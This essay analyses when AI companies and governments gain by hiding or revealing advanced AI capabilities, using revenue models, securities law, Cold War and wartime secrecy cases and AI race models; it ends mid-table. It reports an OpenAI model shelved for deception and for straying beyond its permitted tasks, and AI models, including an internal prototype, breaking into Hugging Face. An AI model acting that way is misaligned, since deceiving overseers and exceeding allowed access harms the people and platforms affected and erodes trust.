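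The company makes more by hiding the system than by releasing it only if V is more than 500. If V is 300, it makes $3.6 billion by hiding the system and $4.8 billion by releasing it. If V is 1,000, it makes $12 billion by hiding the system and $9 billion by releasing it.

The result depends heavily on how much rivals learn from a release. If releasing the system shortened the lead only to 9 months, V would have to exceed 1,500 for hiding to be worthwhile. If it shortened the lead to 3 months, V would have to exceed only about 167.

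The company could also hide the system first and sell it later. Suppose rivals would need 12 months to build such a system independently, or 6 months to copy it after release. The company could then use it in secret for 6 months and sell it for the next 6 without shortening its lead. That would be worth 12 × V + 3,000, more than either of the original choices. With V at 300, it comes to $6.6 billion.

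A company rarely knows how close its rivals are. If a rival finished after 8 months, the company that waited would have only 2 months of sales. With V at 300, it would make $3.4 billion, compared with $4.8 billion if it had released the system immediately. A company that thinks a rival is close behind therefore has good reason to release early.

A company might announce a breakthrough to raise money on better terms. Suppose the better terms are worth $3 billion. The company could get them by releasing the system, or by announcing it and keeping it for internal use. An announcement alone might shorten its lead over rivals by 2 months, because they would learn what was possible.

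| Choice | Value if V is 300 | Value if V is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the system | $3.6 billion | $12 billion |
| Announce it but keep it | $6 billion | $13 billion |
| Release it immediately | $7.8 billion | $12 billion |

A company that gets a lot of value from using its own system may therefore do best to announce it without selling it. It could also show the system only to a few large investors who have signed confidentiality agreements, and raise some of the money without telling its rivals anything.

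AI that does AI research makes hiding more attractive, because each month of internal use can make the next month more valuable. Suppose V starts at $300 million a month but grows by 15% each month as the system improves itself. Leaving fundraising aside, hiding the system would be worth about $8.7 billion over 12 months, compared with $5.6 billion from releasing it at once. With these numbers, hiding is worth more than releasing if V grows by more than about 6% a month.

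V is hard to estimate in practice, but at present it is probably small compared with sales. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's November 2026 report on research acceleration. If 1,000 researchers each used that much every working day, the total would be about $50 million a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. Research can be worth far more than the computing it uses, but it would have to be worth about a hundred times more to match those sales.

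Anthropic also reported in April 2026 that AI-assisted research did not explain the unusually large improvement in its Claude Mythos Preview model. It judged that the model could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less sure of this than for any earlier model. If a later model could do that, a company might give up a great deal of revenue to keep it for internal use, though the company would still need enough money to pay for its chips.

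### What have AI companies hidden and disclosed?

The best-known recent cases differ in what the company kept back and in how it explained the decision.

| Case | What the company kept back | What it disclosed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | The full text of the model's reasoning | A summary of the reasoning | User experience, safety monitoring and competitive advantage |
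| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access to the model | Test results and risks, with access for selected organisations | Attackers could use its hacking abilities |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model | Its failure to meet the company's standards in alignment tests | Safety |
| OpenAI's mathematics results, October 2026 | The model and most of its reasoning | 722 manuscripts and the approximate number of problems tried | Testing internal models helps it build better tools for science |
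| OpenAI's research figures, November 2026 | The training methods behind its research agents | How often the agents succeeded and how much AI its researchers used | Progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | The models | Some of their results, and general statements about safety | Safety |

AI companies often use mathematics to announce a new capability. In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that the company had no plans to release a similar model for months. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that people at a leading laboratory "usually know where frontier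 capabilities are months before anyone else".

OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). That summer it revealed its next product, GPT-6 Astra, through another set of mathematical results, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*. Astra went on sale about five weeks later, the same week Axios published *AI is changing math* (2026).

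Publishing a mathematical proof that its model found partly solves Arrow's problem for a company, which is that showing buyers the value of information can mean giving it away. Anyone with the right training can check the proof, so investors and customers have good evidence that the model is capable, but the proof does not reveal how the company trained the model. Rivals do learn what is possible, as they did from OpenAI's graph of o1's performance.

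The October release of 722 manuscripts followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A committee of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI followed the committee's advice on how to publish the results but refused to stop the tests.

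Companies do not always choose when to disclose a model. In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the public learned of it because OpenAI had to explain the attack.

### Safety, cost or rivalry?

A company might hold back a model because it is dangerous or too expensive to run, or because rivals would learn from it. It might also fear how voters would react, though it is unlikely to say so. These motives often lead to the same decision, so outsiders have to look for details that fit one explanation better than the others.

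Mythos Preview is hard to classify as concealment or disclosure. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access to about 50 organisations, including large software companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic also published 244 pages about the model's abilities and risks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

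Anthropic's later behaviour mostly fits the safety explanation. It gave early access to organisations that could repair the flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for approved users, as two configurations of one model, so they differ in their restrictions, as one would expect if danger was the main concern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself and chose not to.

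WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Mythos 1 Access Status* says that by 22 May software maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, and that Anthropic gave this slow progress as its reason for waiting. Yet Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three weeks later, when most of the flaws were probably still there. It had apparently decided that its safeguards were good enough without the repairs.

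Cost and rivalry could also have contributed. Anthropic charged its partners five times the price of its Opus 4.7 model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, on the fan site Claude Fast. If the model was also expensive to run, as it may have been, a general release would have used a lot of scarce computing capacity. A general release would also have given competitors more of the model's answers to train their own models on. By the time of the public release, Anthropic's staff had been using some version of the model for 15 weeks, nearly as long as the average lag between the best closed and open-weight models.

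Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require it to restrict the model, so it used its own judgement. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted without knowing what the model cost to run, how much computing Anthropic could spare and when the safeguards were ready. The timing of the announcement is also hard to interpret. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that news of the model had already leaked on 26 March, and without the leak Anthropic might have kept quiet for longer.

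Cost seems a poor explanation for keeping the mathematics model private. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even if every failed attempt took as long, the total would be only about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups of results, which many universities would pay for. Safety and rivalry remain plausible explanations. OpenAI's stated reason explains why it kept testing the model, but not why it didn't release it.

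OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a safety motive, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. Shelving it may not have cost OpenAI much, however, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. An unreliable model could also have lost the company customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

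OpenAI openly gave both safety and competition as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning from users. It wanted to check the model's unedited reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, so it could not train the model to make that reasoning fit for customers to see. Monitoring explains why OpenAI kept the reasoning unedited, but it doesn't fully explain why the company hid the text from everyone else, since outside safety researchers could have used it too.

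The motives may become harder to separate as models improve. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training them.

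Keeping the models internal would also be the most profitable choice if they had become valuable enough for research. The companies could still sell particular services built on the models, for example in science or mathematics, which Mills reports as one option. An outsider couldn't tell from this policy whether executives were worried about safety or wanted to keep the best research tools from their competitors. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first by releasing dangerous models, rather than by keeping them internal.

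Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Delaying training is a more convincing sign of concern about safety than delaying release, because the company must also wait to use the model internally.

A company might want to stay ahead partly for safety reasons. Bostrom points out that a developer with a comfortable lead could stop for six months to make its system safe, while one in a close race might lose its lead by doing so. A company could therefore hide its methods from rivals and honestly call this a safety measure. One could judge that claim by whether the company later used the extra time for safety work.

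### What does a company have to tell investors?

Public companies have to disclose more than private ones. Anthropic had gone public on the Nasdaq by late November 2026, so this now applies to one of the two leading AI companies.

Before listing in the United States, a company must file a registration statement that describes its business, finances, main risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. Investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out material information that the law requires. "Material" means that a reasonable investor would think it important. Once listed, the company must report every quarter and announce certain events, such as the completion of a major acquisition, within four business days.

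American law does not generally require a company to disclose a scientific breakthrough, even one that might interest investors. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that misleading half-truths violate the main rule against securities fraud, but silence alone does not. An AI company could therefore say nothing about a secret model, but it could not falsely tell investors that its research had stalled.

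In November 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into a very rich deposit of copper and zinc in Ontario. It kept the discovery secret while it bought the surrounding land, then announced it in April 1964. In 1968 a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason for waiting, but ruled that insiders who had bought its shares before the announcement had broken the law. By the same reasoning, an AI company could probably sign contracts for chips before announcing a breakthrough, much as Hirshleifer's theory suggests, but its employees could not use the secret to trade its shares.

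Nasdaq's rules are stricter and require listed companies to disclose material information promptly. But they allow a delay if the company can keep the information confidential and disclosure would harm its legitimate business aims. European Union law has a similar exception, as long as the delay does not mislead the public. Both exceptions would suit an AI company that wanted to protect its research, at least until the secret leaked. AI transparency laws may require further disclosures.

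The rules on disclosing theft are stricter. An American listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, unless the Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. A company whose secret model was stolen might therefore have to report the theft before it had announced the model.

Private companies don't have to publish quarterly reports, but the rule against fraud still applies when they sell shares. If a private company exaggerated a breakthrough to raise money, its investors could sue.

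Financial reports would eventually give outsiders clues about a secret system. Spending on computing might rise much faster than sales, or costs might fall for no obvious reason. But a newly listed company has up to 45 days after a quarter ends to file its report. If it began using a secret system on the first day of the quarter, investors might see no trace of it in the accounts for four and a half months, which is slightly longer than the average lag of open-weight models.

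## When does a government gain by hiding a capability?

Governments have no shareholders to inform, but they can't use a capability to deter rivals or reassure allies if nobody knows about it. Most research on this problem concerns weapons, so its conclusions apply only partly to a technology whose main value is economic.

### When showing a weapon can ruin it

Unlike a tank, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy learns about it, because the enemy can fix the flaw. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons and methods that depend on secrecy in this way. A government that hides such a capability can't use it to deter a rival or win concessions. If the government claims to have the capability without proving it, the rival may suspect a bluff, but proof would allow the rival to develop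 countermeasures.

Scholars had mostly assumed that governments would keep clandestine military capabilities secret. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that revealing them can benefit a government during a long peacetime competition. The benefit depends on whether the government has other ways to do the same job and on how easily the rival could respond.

| | Rival could respond easily | Rival would respond slowly |
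|---|---|---|
| The only way to do the job | Hide it | Depends on the details |
| One of several ways | Depends on the details | Reveal it |

East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret. But when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the US government revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications so that it could show the Soviet government was lying about the attack. The United States had other ways to gather such intelligence, and changing the communications would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

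The value of hiding a capability also depends on whether a government is at war, in a crisis or at peace. Long says in a 2021 International Security podcast interview, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, that a government at war will simply use what it has. In a crisis, he says, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weakness and return two years later. He thinks revealing does the most good in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* is more favorable to revealing capabilities in a crisis, for instance as a substitute for military action.

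### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main example is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, the missiles' short range forced the submarines to patrol fairly close to American coasts, as USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* explains, and the US Navy became very good at following them. The tracking also gave the United States a warning of war that it could get in few other ways. American officials thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily, for instance by making their submarines quieter. Both of Green and Long's conditions favoured secrecy, and the government kept the tracking secret.

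The Soviets found out anyway from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy whose ring went undetected for nearly 18 years, according to The War Horse's *Cold War Operation Atrina When Nuclear Subs Reached US Coast*. They built much longer-range missiles and kept the submarines near home, where other Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that the Soviet navy had long preferred defence and that longer-range missiles let it act on that preference. It might therefore have moved its submarines even without Walker's information.

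By the 1980s the US Navy could again find many Soviet submarines, and this time its admirals said so openly, including to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew why the Americans kept finding them. A former American official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks this worked fairly well, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet Union's other problems in that decade.

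A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets know that it had aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, while apparently feeding them false technical details. By 1988, the CIA had found no Soviet system for defeating these stealth aircraft. Holmes suggests that a navy could prove it can hit ships from a certain distance without revealing its missile's technical data. He also points out that extreme secrecy can weaken a military, because forces that never practise with a weapon may use it badly.

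In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog respond to Green and Long by raising the risk that a revealed technology will spread, which is separate from the risk of countermeasures. A rival that learns about stealth aircraft might build better radar, but it might also build its own stealth aircraft, and so might other countries. Green and Long's stealth example suggests a partial answer, which is to show the result while hiding the method. But rivals can learn where to look from evidence that something works, as OpenAI's o1 showed.

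### Why a rival may not believe an announcement

Governments also have reasons to lie about their strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two states dividing $100, where a war would cost each $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know about their forces and agreeing on the likely result.

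States may not reveal their true strength because each wants a better deal. A weak state can gain by exaggerating its strength if the other side then makes concessions. A strong state may hide a weapon because revealing it would make it less useful or spoil a surprise attack. Any state would announce whatever got it the best deal, so the other side learns nothing from words alone. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it has a drawback that might deter a weaker state.

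A government that simply announced it had AGI would face the same disbelief. It could publish the system's mathematical proofs, as OpenAI has done, but rivals would still have to guess how well the system could run factories or design weapons.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated in 1957 when he boasted that his country was "turning out missiles like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how this backfired. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could instead of giving way. By 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviets had only 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000.

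Mahnken warns in *Selective Disclosure* that if the United States keeps its weapons too secret, rivals may become overconfident and start a war they would otherwise have avoided.

### What changes when the advantage is economic

A government tends to lose less by revealing an economic capability than by revealing a clandestine weapon. The weapon can lose all its value once a rival knows how to counter it, while a productive technology usually keeps much of its value even after rivals copy it. If Chinese factories adopt an American way of making steel, American factories can still use it, though they will probably earn less from it.

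Hiding general AI would earn a country less than using it openly, because most of the income comes from using the technology widely or selling it. Suppose a country with a $30 trillion economy develops AI that would raise output by 10%, or $3 trillion a year, if everyone used it. If the government restricts it to secret projects that make up 1% of the economy, the gain might be only $30 billion a year. Suppose also that rivals would need five years to match a secret system but only two years to match one in open use. Five years of secret use would bring in $150 billion, while two years of open use would bring in $6 trillion. Open use would also keep producing income after rivals caught up.

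A government that cared only about staying ahead would reach the same conclusion with these numbers, because open use would put it $3 trillion a year ahead, even if only for two years. Secret use would have to be about 40 times as valuable to match that. This could happen if the secret system sped up AI research so much that the country soon had far better technology than anyone else. In the RAND model's terms, the economic case for hiding a general AI system depends largely on whether the technology gap would widen by itself.

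A government gives up much less by keeping only the method secret than by hiding the capability itself. It can let companies sell access to a model worldwide while helping them protect the weights and training methods. The United States apparently had to plant false information to reveal stealth technology while hiding how it worked, but an AI company can show what its model does without revealing the method whenever it sells answers over the internet. Protection is incomplete because rivals can train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. Still, a secret that leaks slowly can prolong a lead without giving up the sales.

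A country could also use the method at home and sell only the resulting goods. Foreign customers would learn that its cars had become cheaper, but not necessarily how. The country would give up income from selling AI services but keep the larger gain from using AI throughout its economy.

A government that hides an entire system also risks sabotage if a rival discovers the project and takes it for a military one.

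### Is a race safer when nobody knows who is ahead?

Secrecy may also affect how much risk each side takes. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

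The value of success is 1 and the value of a disaster is 0. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the winner's level of safety, up to a maximum of 1, is

**If it knows only its own capability: capability / (1 + e)**

**If both capabilities are public: lead over the rival / e**

Suppose e is 1 and the stronger team has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk of disaster. If it sees that its rival has a capability of 1.2, it cuts its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 70%. If it sees that the rival has only 0.5, it can choose complete safety and still stay ahead. Public information therefore makes a race more dangerous when the teams are close, but safer when one is far ahead.

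Whether public information raises the overall risk depends on how often races are close and how much the teams dislike each other. The paper's formulas give these average risks for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

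Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so the cases of private and public information are more realistic.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a number m that measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. They find that public information is usually safer than private, except when small leads are very decisive. In the example they plot, private information becomes safer when m rises above about 6. When luck matters a lot, a state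 has little to gain by cutting corners to overtake a close rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the space race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States revived a delayed project. One US launch failed in December and another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often secrecy prevents a race. The researchers can also measure m only indirectly, from people's own reports of how certain they were.

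For AI, m would be high if a small lead grew by itself and low if followers usually caught up. Publishing each side's progress would then be most dangerous in an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few weeks could decide who won. Both models also leave out imitation, so a state that reveals its capability shows its rival where the two stand but doesn't help the rival improve. If an announcement also helped a distant follower copy the leader, it could turn a one-sided race into a close one.

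A third model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes from RAND and asks when two countries would agree to slow down. Each chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than half. Both countries will accelerate, whatever they expect the other to do, if

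**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 12. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 20, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it, but would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

Both countries in this game have the same information about the rewards and risks, so the game can't show whether hiding capabilities is safer. But it shows why secrecy about conduct can be harmful. When c is 20, a country that can't check whether its rival is holding back may accelerate out of fear. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification.

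In these models, racing becomes more dangerous the more strongly each side prefers winning to letting the other side win. Their results on information are compatible because they concern different facts about a rival. It can be dangerous for a government to learn that its rival is only slightly behind, but evidence that the rival is taking precautions can reassure it. Ideally, governments would hide their exact progress and let others inspect their safety measures.

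It would be hard to inspect AI development without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, argues that inspections are riskier when a technology is closely tied to both the armed forces and the civilian economy, because a country can expose its other capabilities by proving that it is keeping an agreement. An inspector who checked how an American company trained its AI models might also learn how to train better ones.

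The economic side of AI makes it easier for governments to avoid a race. If the second country to reach AGI would still earn most of the benefits, B would be close to A. Raising B from 40 to 80 in the example cuts the left-hand side of the condition from 12 to 4, so a cost of 10 would be enough to make a joint slowdown possible. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which the leader gives up part of its advantage by sharing some discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology.

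### The atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The government told a few congressional leaders about the project in 1944. Harry Truman didn't receive a full briefing until he became president in April 1945.

Soviet intelligence knew much more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed it secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The secrecy itself was also a clue. American physicists began to withhold their results on nuclear fission around 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from Western journals. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

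The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. If so, better security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. Spies told the Soviets which design worked, but they still had to mine the uranium and build the reactors themselves. They had capable physicists and a government willing to spend whatever the project needed, so they would have caught up even without the stolen design.

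*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying can also make a race more dangerous, by increasing hostility and shrinking the lead that lets the front-runner spend more on safety. But it also warns that the secrecy needed to stop spies could make AI systems harder for outsiders to understand.

German secrecy also affected the Americans, who raced to build the atomic bomb partly because they didn't know how little progress Germany had made. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

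Using the bomb revealed its existence, and the United States government published a general account of the project within days. A 1946 law kept the details secret, even from Britain, whose scientists had helped with the work. This fits Green and Long's advice to show the effect and hide the method. The bomb was valuable as a threat, so the government lost little income by not selling it. Nuclear power, by contrast, had commercial value, but the same law kept private companies from owning reactors until Congress changed it in 1954. Britain opened a large nuclear power station in 1956, a year before the United States did. Britain had other reasons to hurry, including a shortage of coal, but the restrictions probably also slowed the United States.

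### Colossus

Colossus was an electronic computer that Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, designed to help break a cipher used by the German high command. The first one began work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in early 1944, and Britain had ten by the end of the war. Colossus fit Green and Long's conditions for hiding a capability almost perfectly, because Britain had no other equally fast way to break the cipher, and the Germans could have changed the cipher if they had found out about Colossus.

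Those reasons weakened after Germany surrendered, but Britain still didn't want other countries to know how well it could break codes. It dismantled most of the Colossus machines and ordered the staff to say nothing about them. The United States unveiled ENIAC in February 1946, and many people came to regard it as the first electronic computer. The British government did not officially release information about Colossus until the 1970s.

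Flowers lost an opportunity because of the secrecy. According to a widely repeated account, he asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine, and the bank refused because it didn't believe such a machine could work. He couldn't tell the bank that he had already built several. This resembles Arrow's problem of selling an idea without giving it away, except that Flowers wasn't allowed to reveal his even to get the loan.

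How much secrecy harmed British computing as a whole is less clear. Some people who knew about Colossus took that experience into later work. Max Newman, who had run the section that used it, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University, where in 1948 a team ran the first program stored in an electronic computer's memory. A British company, Ferranti, delivered one of the first commercial computers in 1951, and the catering firm J. Lyons began using its own computer for office work that year. So Britain was still near the front of computing several years after it hid Colossus. American companies later pulled ahead with the help of a much larger home market and heavy military spending, which they would probably have had even if Britain had revealed Colossus.

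Colossus was also built for codebreaking and couldn't store its programs in memory, so engineers would have had to change it a lot to make it useful for business. A secret general AI system could be put to commercial use much sooner, so hiding it for 30 years would cost far more than hiding Colossus did.

### Secret patents

American wartime patent policy provides better evidence of how secrecy affects later invention, because it affected thousands of inventions at once. From 1940, the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and it stopped examining the application when it did so. An applicant who disclosed the invention could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Applicants could offer the invention to the government and later seek payment, but they couldn't appeal. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) finds that officials issued about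 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, covering about one in 25 patent applications. The affected inventions included work on radar, codes and synthetic materials.

The government cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), an earlier version of Gross's study found that later patents cited secret patents filed in 1945 about 15% more often than those filed in 1940. This suggests that longer secrecy made an invention less useful to later inventors, although inventions from the two years could also have differed in other ways.

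Gross's later version finds that the loss fell mainly on companies outside the government's wartime research programme. Other inventors were less likely to cite these companies' patents if the patents had been secret for a long time, apparently because follow-on inventions never appeared. Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960, and some temporarily stopped patenting. Large companies suffered less. Evidence from the chemical company Du Pont suggests that the orders also delayed the sale of new products.

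The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross searched other patents and publications for new technical terms from the titles of secret patents, and found that the terms rarely appeared until after the war. But this doesn't show how much the secrecy helped, which depends on what Germany and Japan could have done with the inventions and whether they would have discovered them independently.

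American officials worried about the economic cost at the time. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, reported that companies feared foreign competitors would reach the world market first. At a meeting in August 1945, officials from several agencies worried that keeping the policy in peacetime would delay the spread of technology and slow progress.

Congress made the system of patent secrecy orders permanent in 1951, with annual reviews and a right of appeal. The patent office now rarely issues these orders. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. In 2012 it asked for comments on extending secrecy to inventions that mattered for "economic security". Companies and patent lawyers objected that inventors would lose useful technical information and that firms would be unable to sell products whose workings others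 could see. They also warned that the policy could drive research away from the American patent system. An AI company that feared such an order might keep its methods secret instead of applying for a patent, and the government would then know less about them too.

### What the American and Chinese governments restrict

The United States restricts some technical knowledge as well as chips. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country can count as exporting it, so a company may need a licence before a foreign engineer can work on it. Published research is generally exempt. Since 2020 the government has also denied visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military development.

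The US government has been less consistent about trained models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. It later used export-control powers against Anthropic, which effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5. This went further than hiding the method because it also stopped sales. American AI researchers can generally travel and change employers freely, although those with security clearances have to report foreign trips.

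China puts more direct pressure on staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, because they might reveal secrets or be detained. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Since 2020, China has also restricted exports of some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses.

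DeepSeek gives away its models' weights and has published much of its method, so the reported travel limits can't be protecting those. They may be meant to protect unpublished work, or to stop American companies from hiring the people who could do the next piece of research. If so, the policy resembles Britain's old ban on the emigration of skilled workers more than wartime patent secrecy. It could also make the best researchers less willing to work for a Chinese company.

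Wagner and Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, propose narrower controls. They would grade scientific fields and subfields green, yellow or red according to the security risk of working with China. This would let most research continue openly while concentrating protection on the most sensitive work. AI as a whole would be hard to grade, because the same methods serve civilian and military purposes.

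## Could a breakthrough stay secret, and what would secrecy do to everyone else?

Travel limits and secrecy orders can slow the spread of a method, but a general AI system would also need large data centres, expensive chips and at least a few human staff. Any of these could reveal the system, though most clues would be incomplete. Outsiders might learn that it exists, for example, but not what it can do or how its developer made it.

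### How outsiders might find out

Data centres are the hardest part to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power each site draws. But a data centre used for answering customers' questions looks the same from above as one used to run a million automated researchers. A company could switch its chips from serving customers to secret research without building anything or using more electricity.

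An analyst might still notice that a company has more chips than its sales can explain. If a company had a million chips and its sales could account for only 600,000, the other 400,000 might be running a secret system, but they might also be training next year's product. Chip orders are also ambiguous, because they usually come well before any breakthrough and all the leading companies want as many chips as they can get.

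Unexplained results are better evidence of capability. A company that suddenly halved its costs, or solved hard problems in several sciences at once, would attract attention. It could delay that attention by crediting its human staff, or by using the system to trade in financial markets, where firms rarely explain how they make money. An accident is harder to disguise. The public learned about one of OpenAI's internal prototypes only because the prototype took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

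Employees can reveal more than any satellite, and the risk of a leak rises quickly with the number who know. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any given month. The chance that it stays secret for six months is about 0.25%, compared with about 74% if 50 people know. Automated research could therefore make secrecy much easier, because a company would need fewer people. The company could also read everything its AI systems wrote and erase their memories, which no employer can do with human staff.

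A leaker would also need proof. An employee who announced online that an intelligence explosion had begun would sound like the many people who exaggerate what AI can do. Outsiders would probably want internal documents or records of the system at work.

Foreign spies could obtain everything, including the weights, but their government would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The public could therefore know nothing about a project that a rival state knew well, as happened with the atomic bomb. The clues compare roughly as follows.

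| Clue | What it could reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
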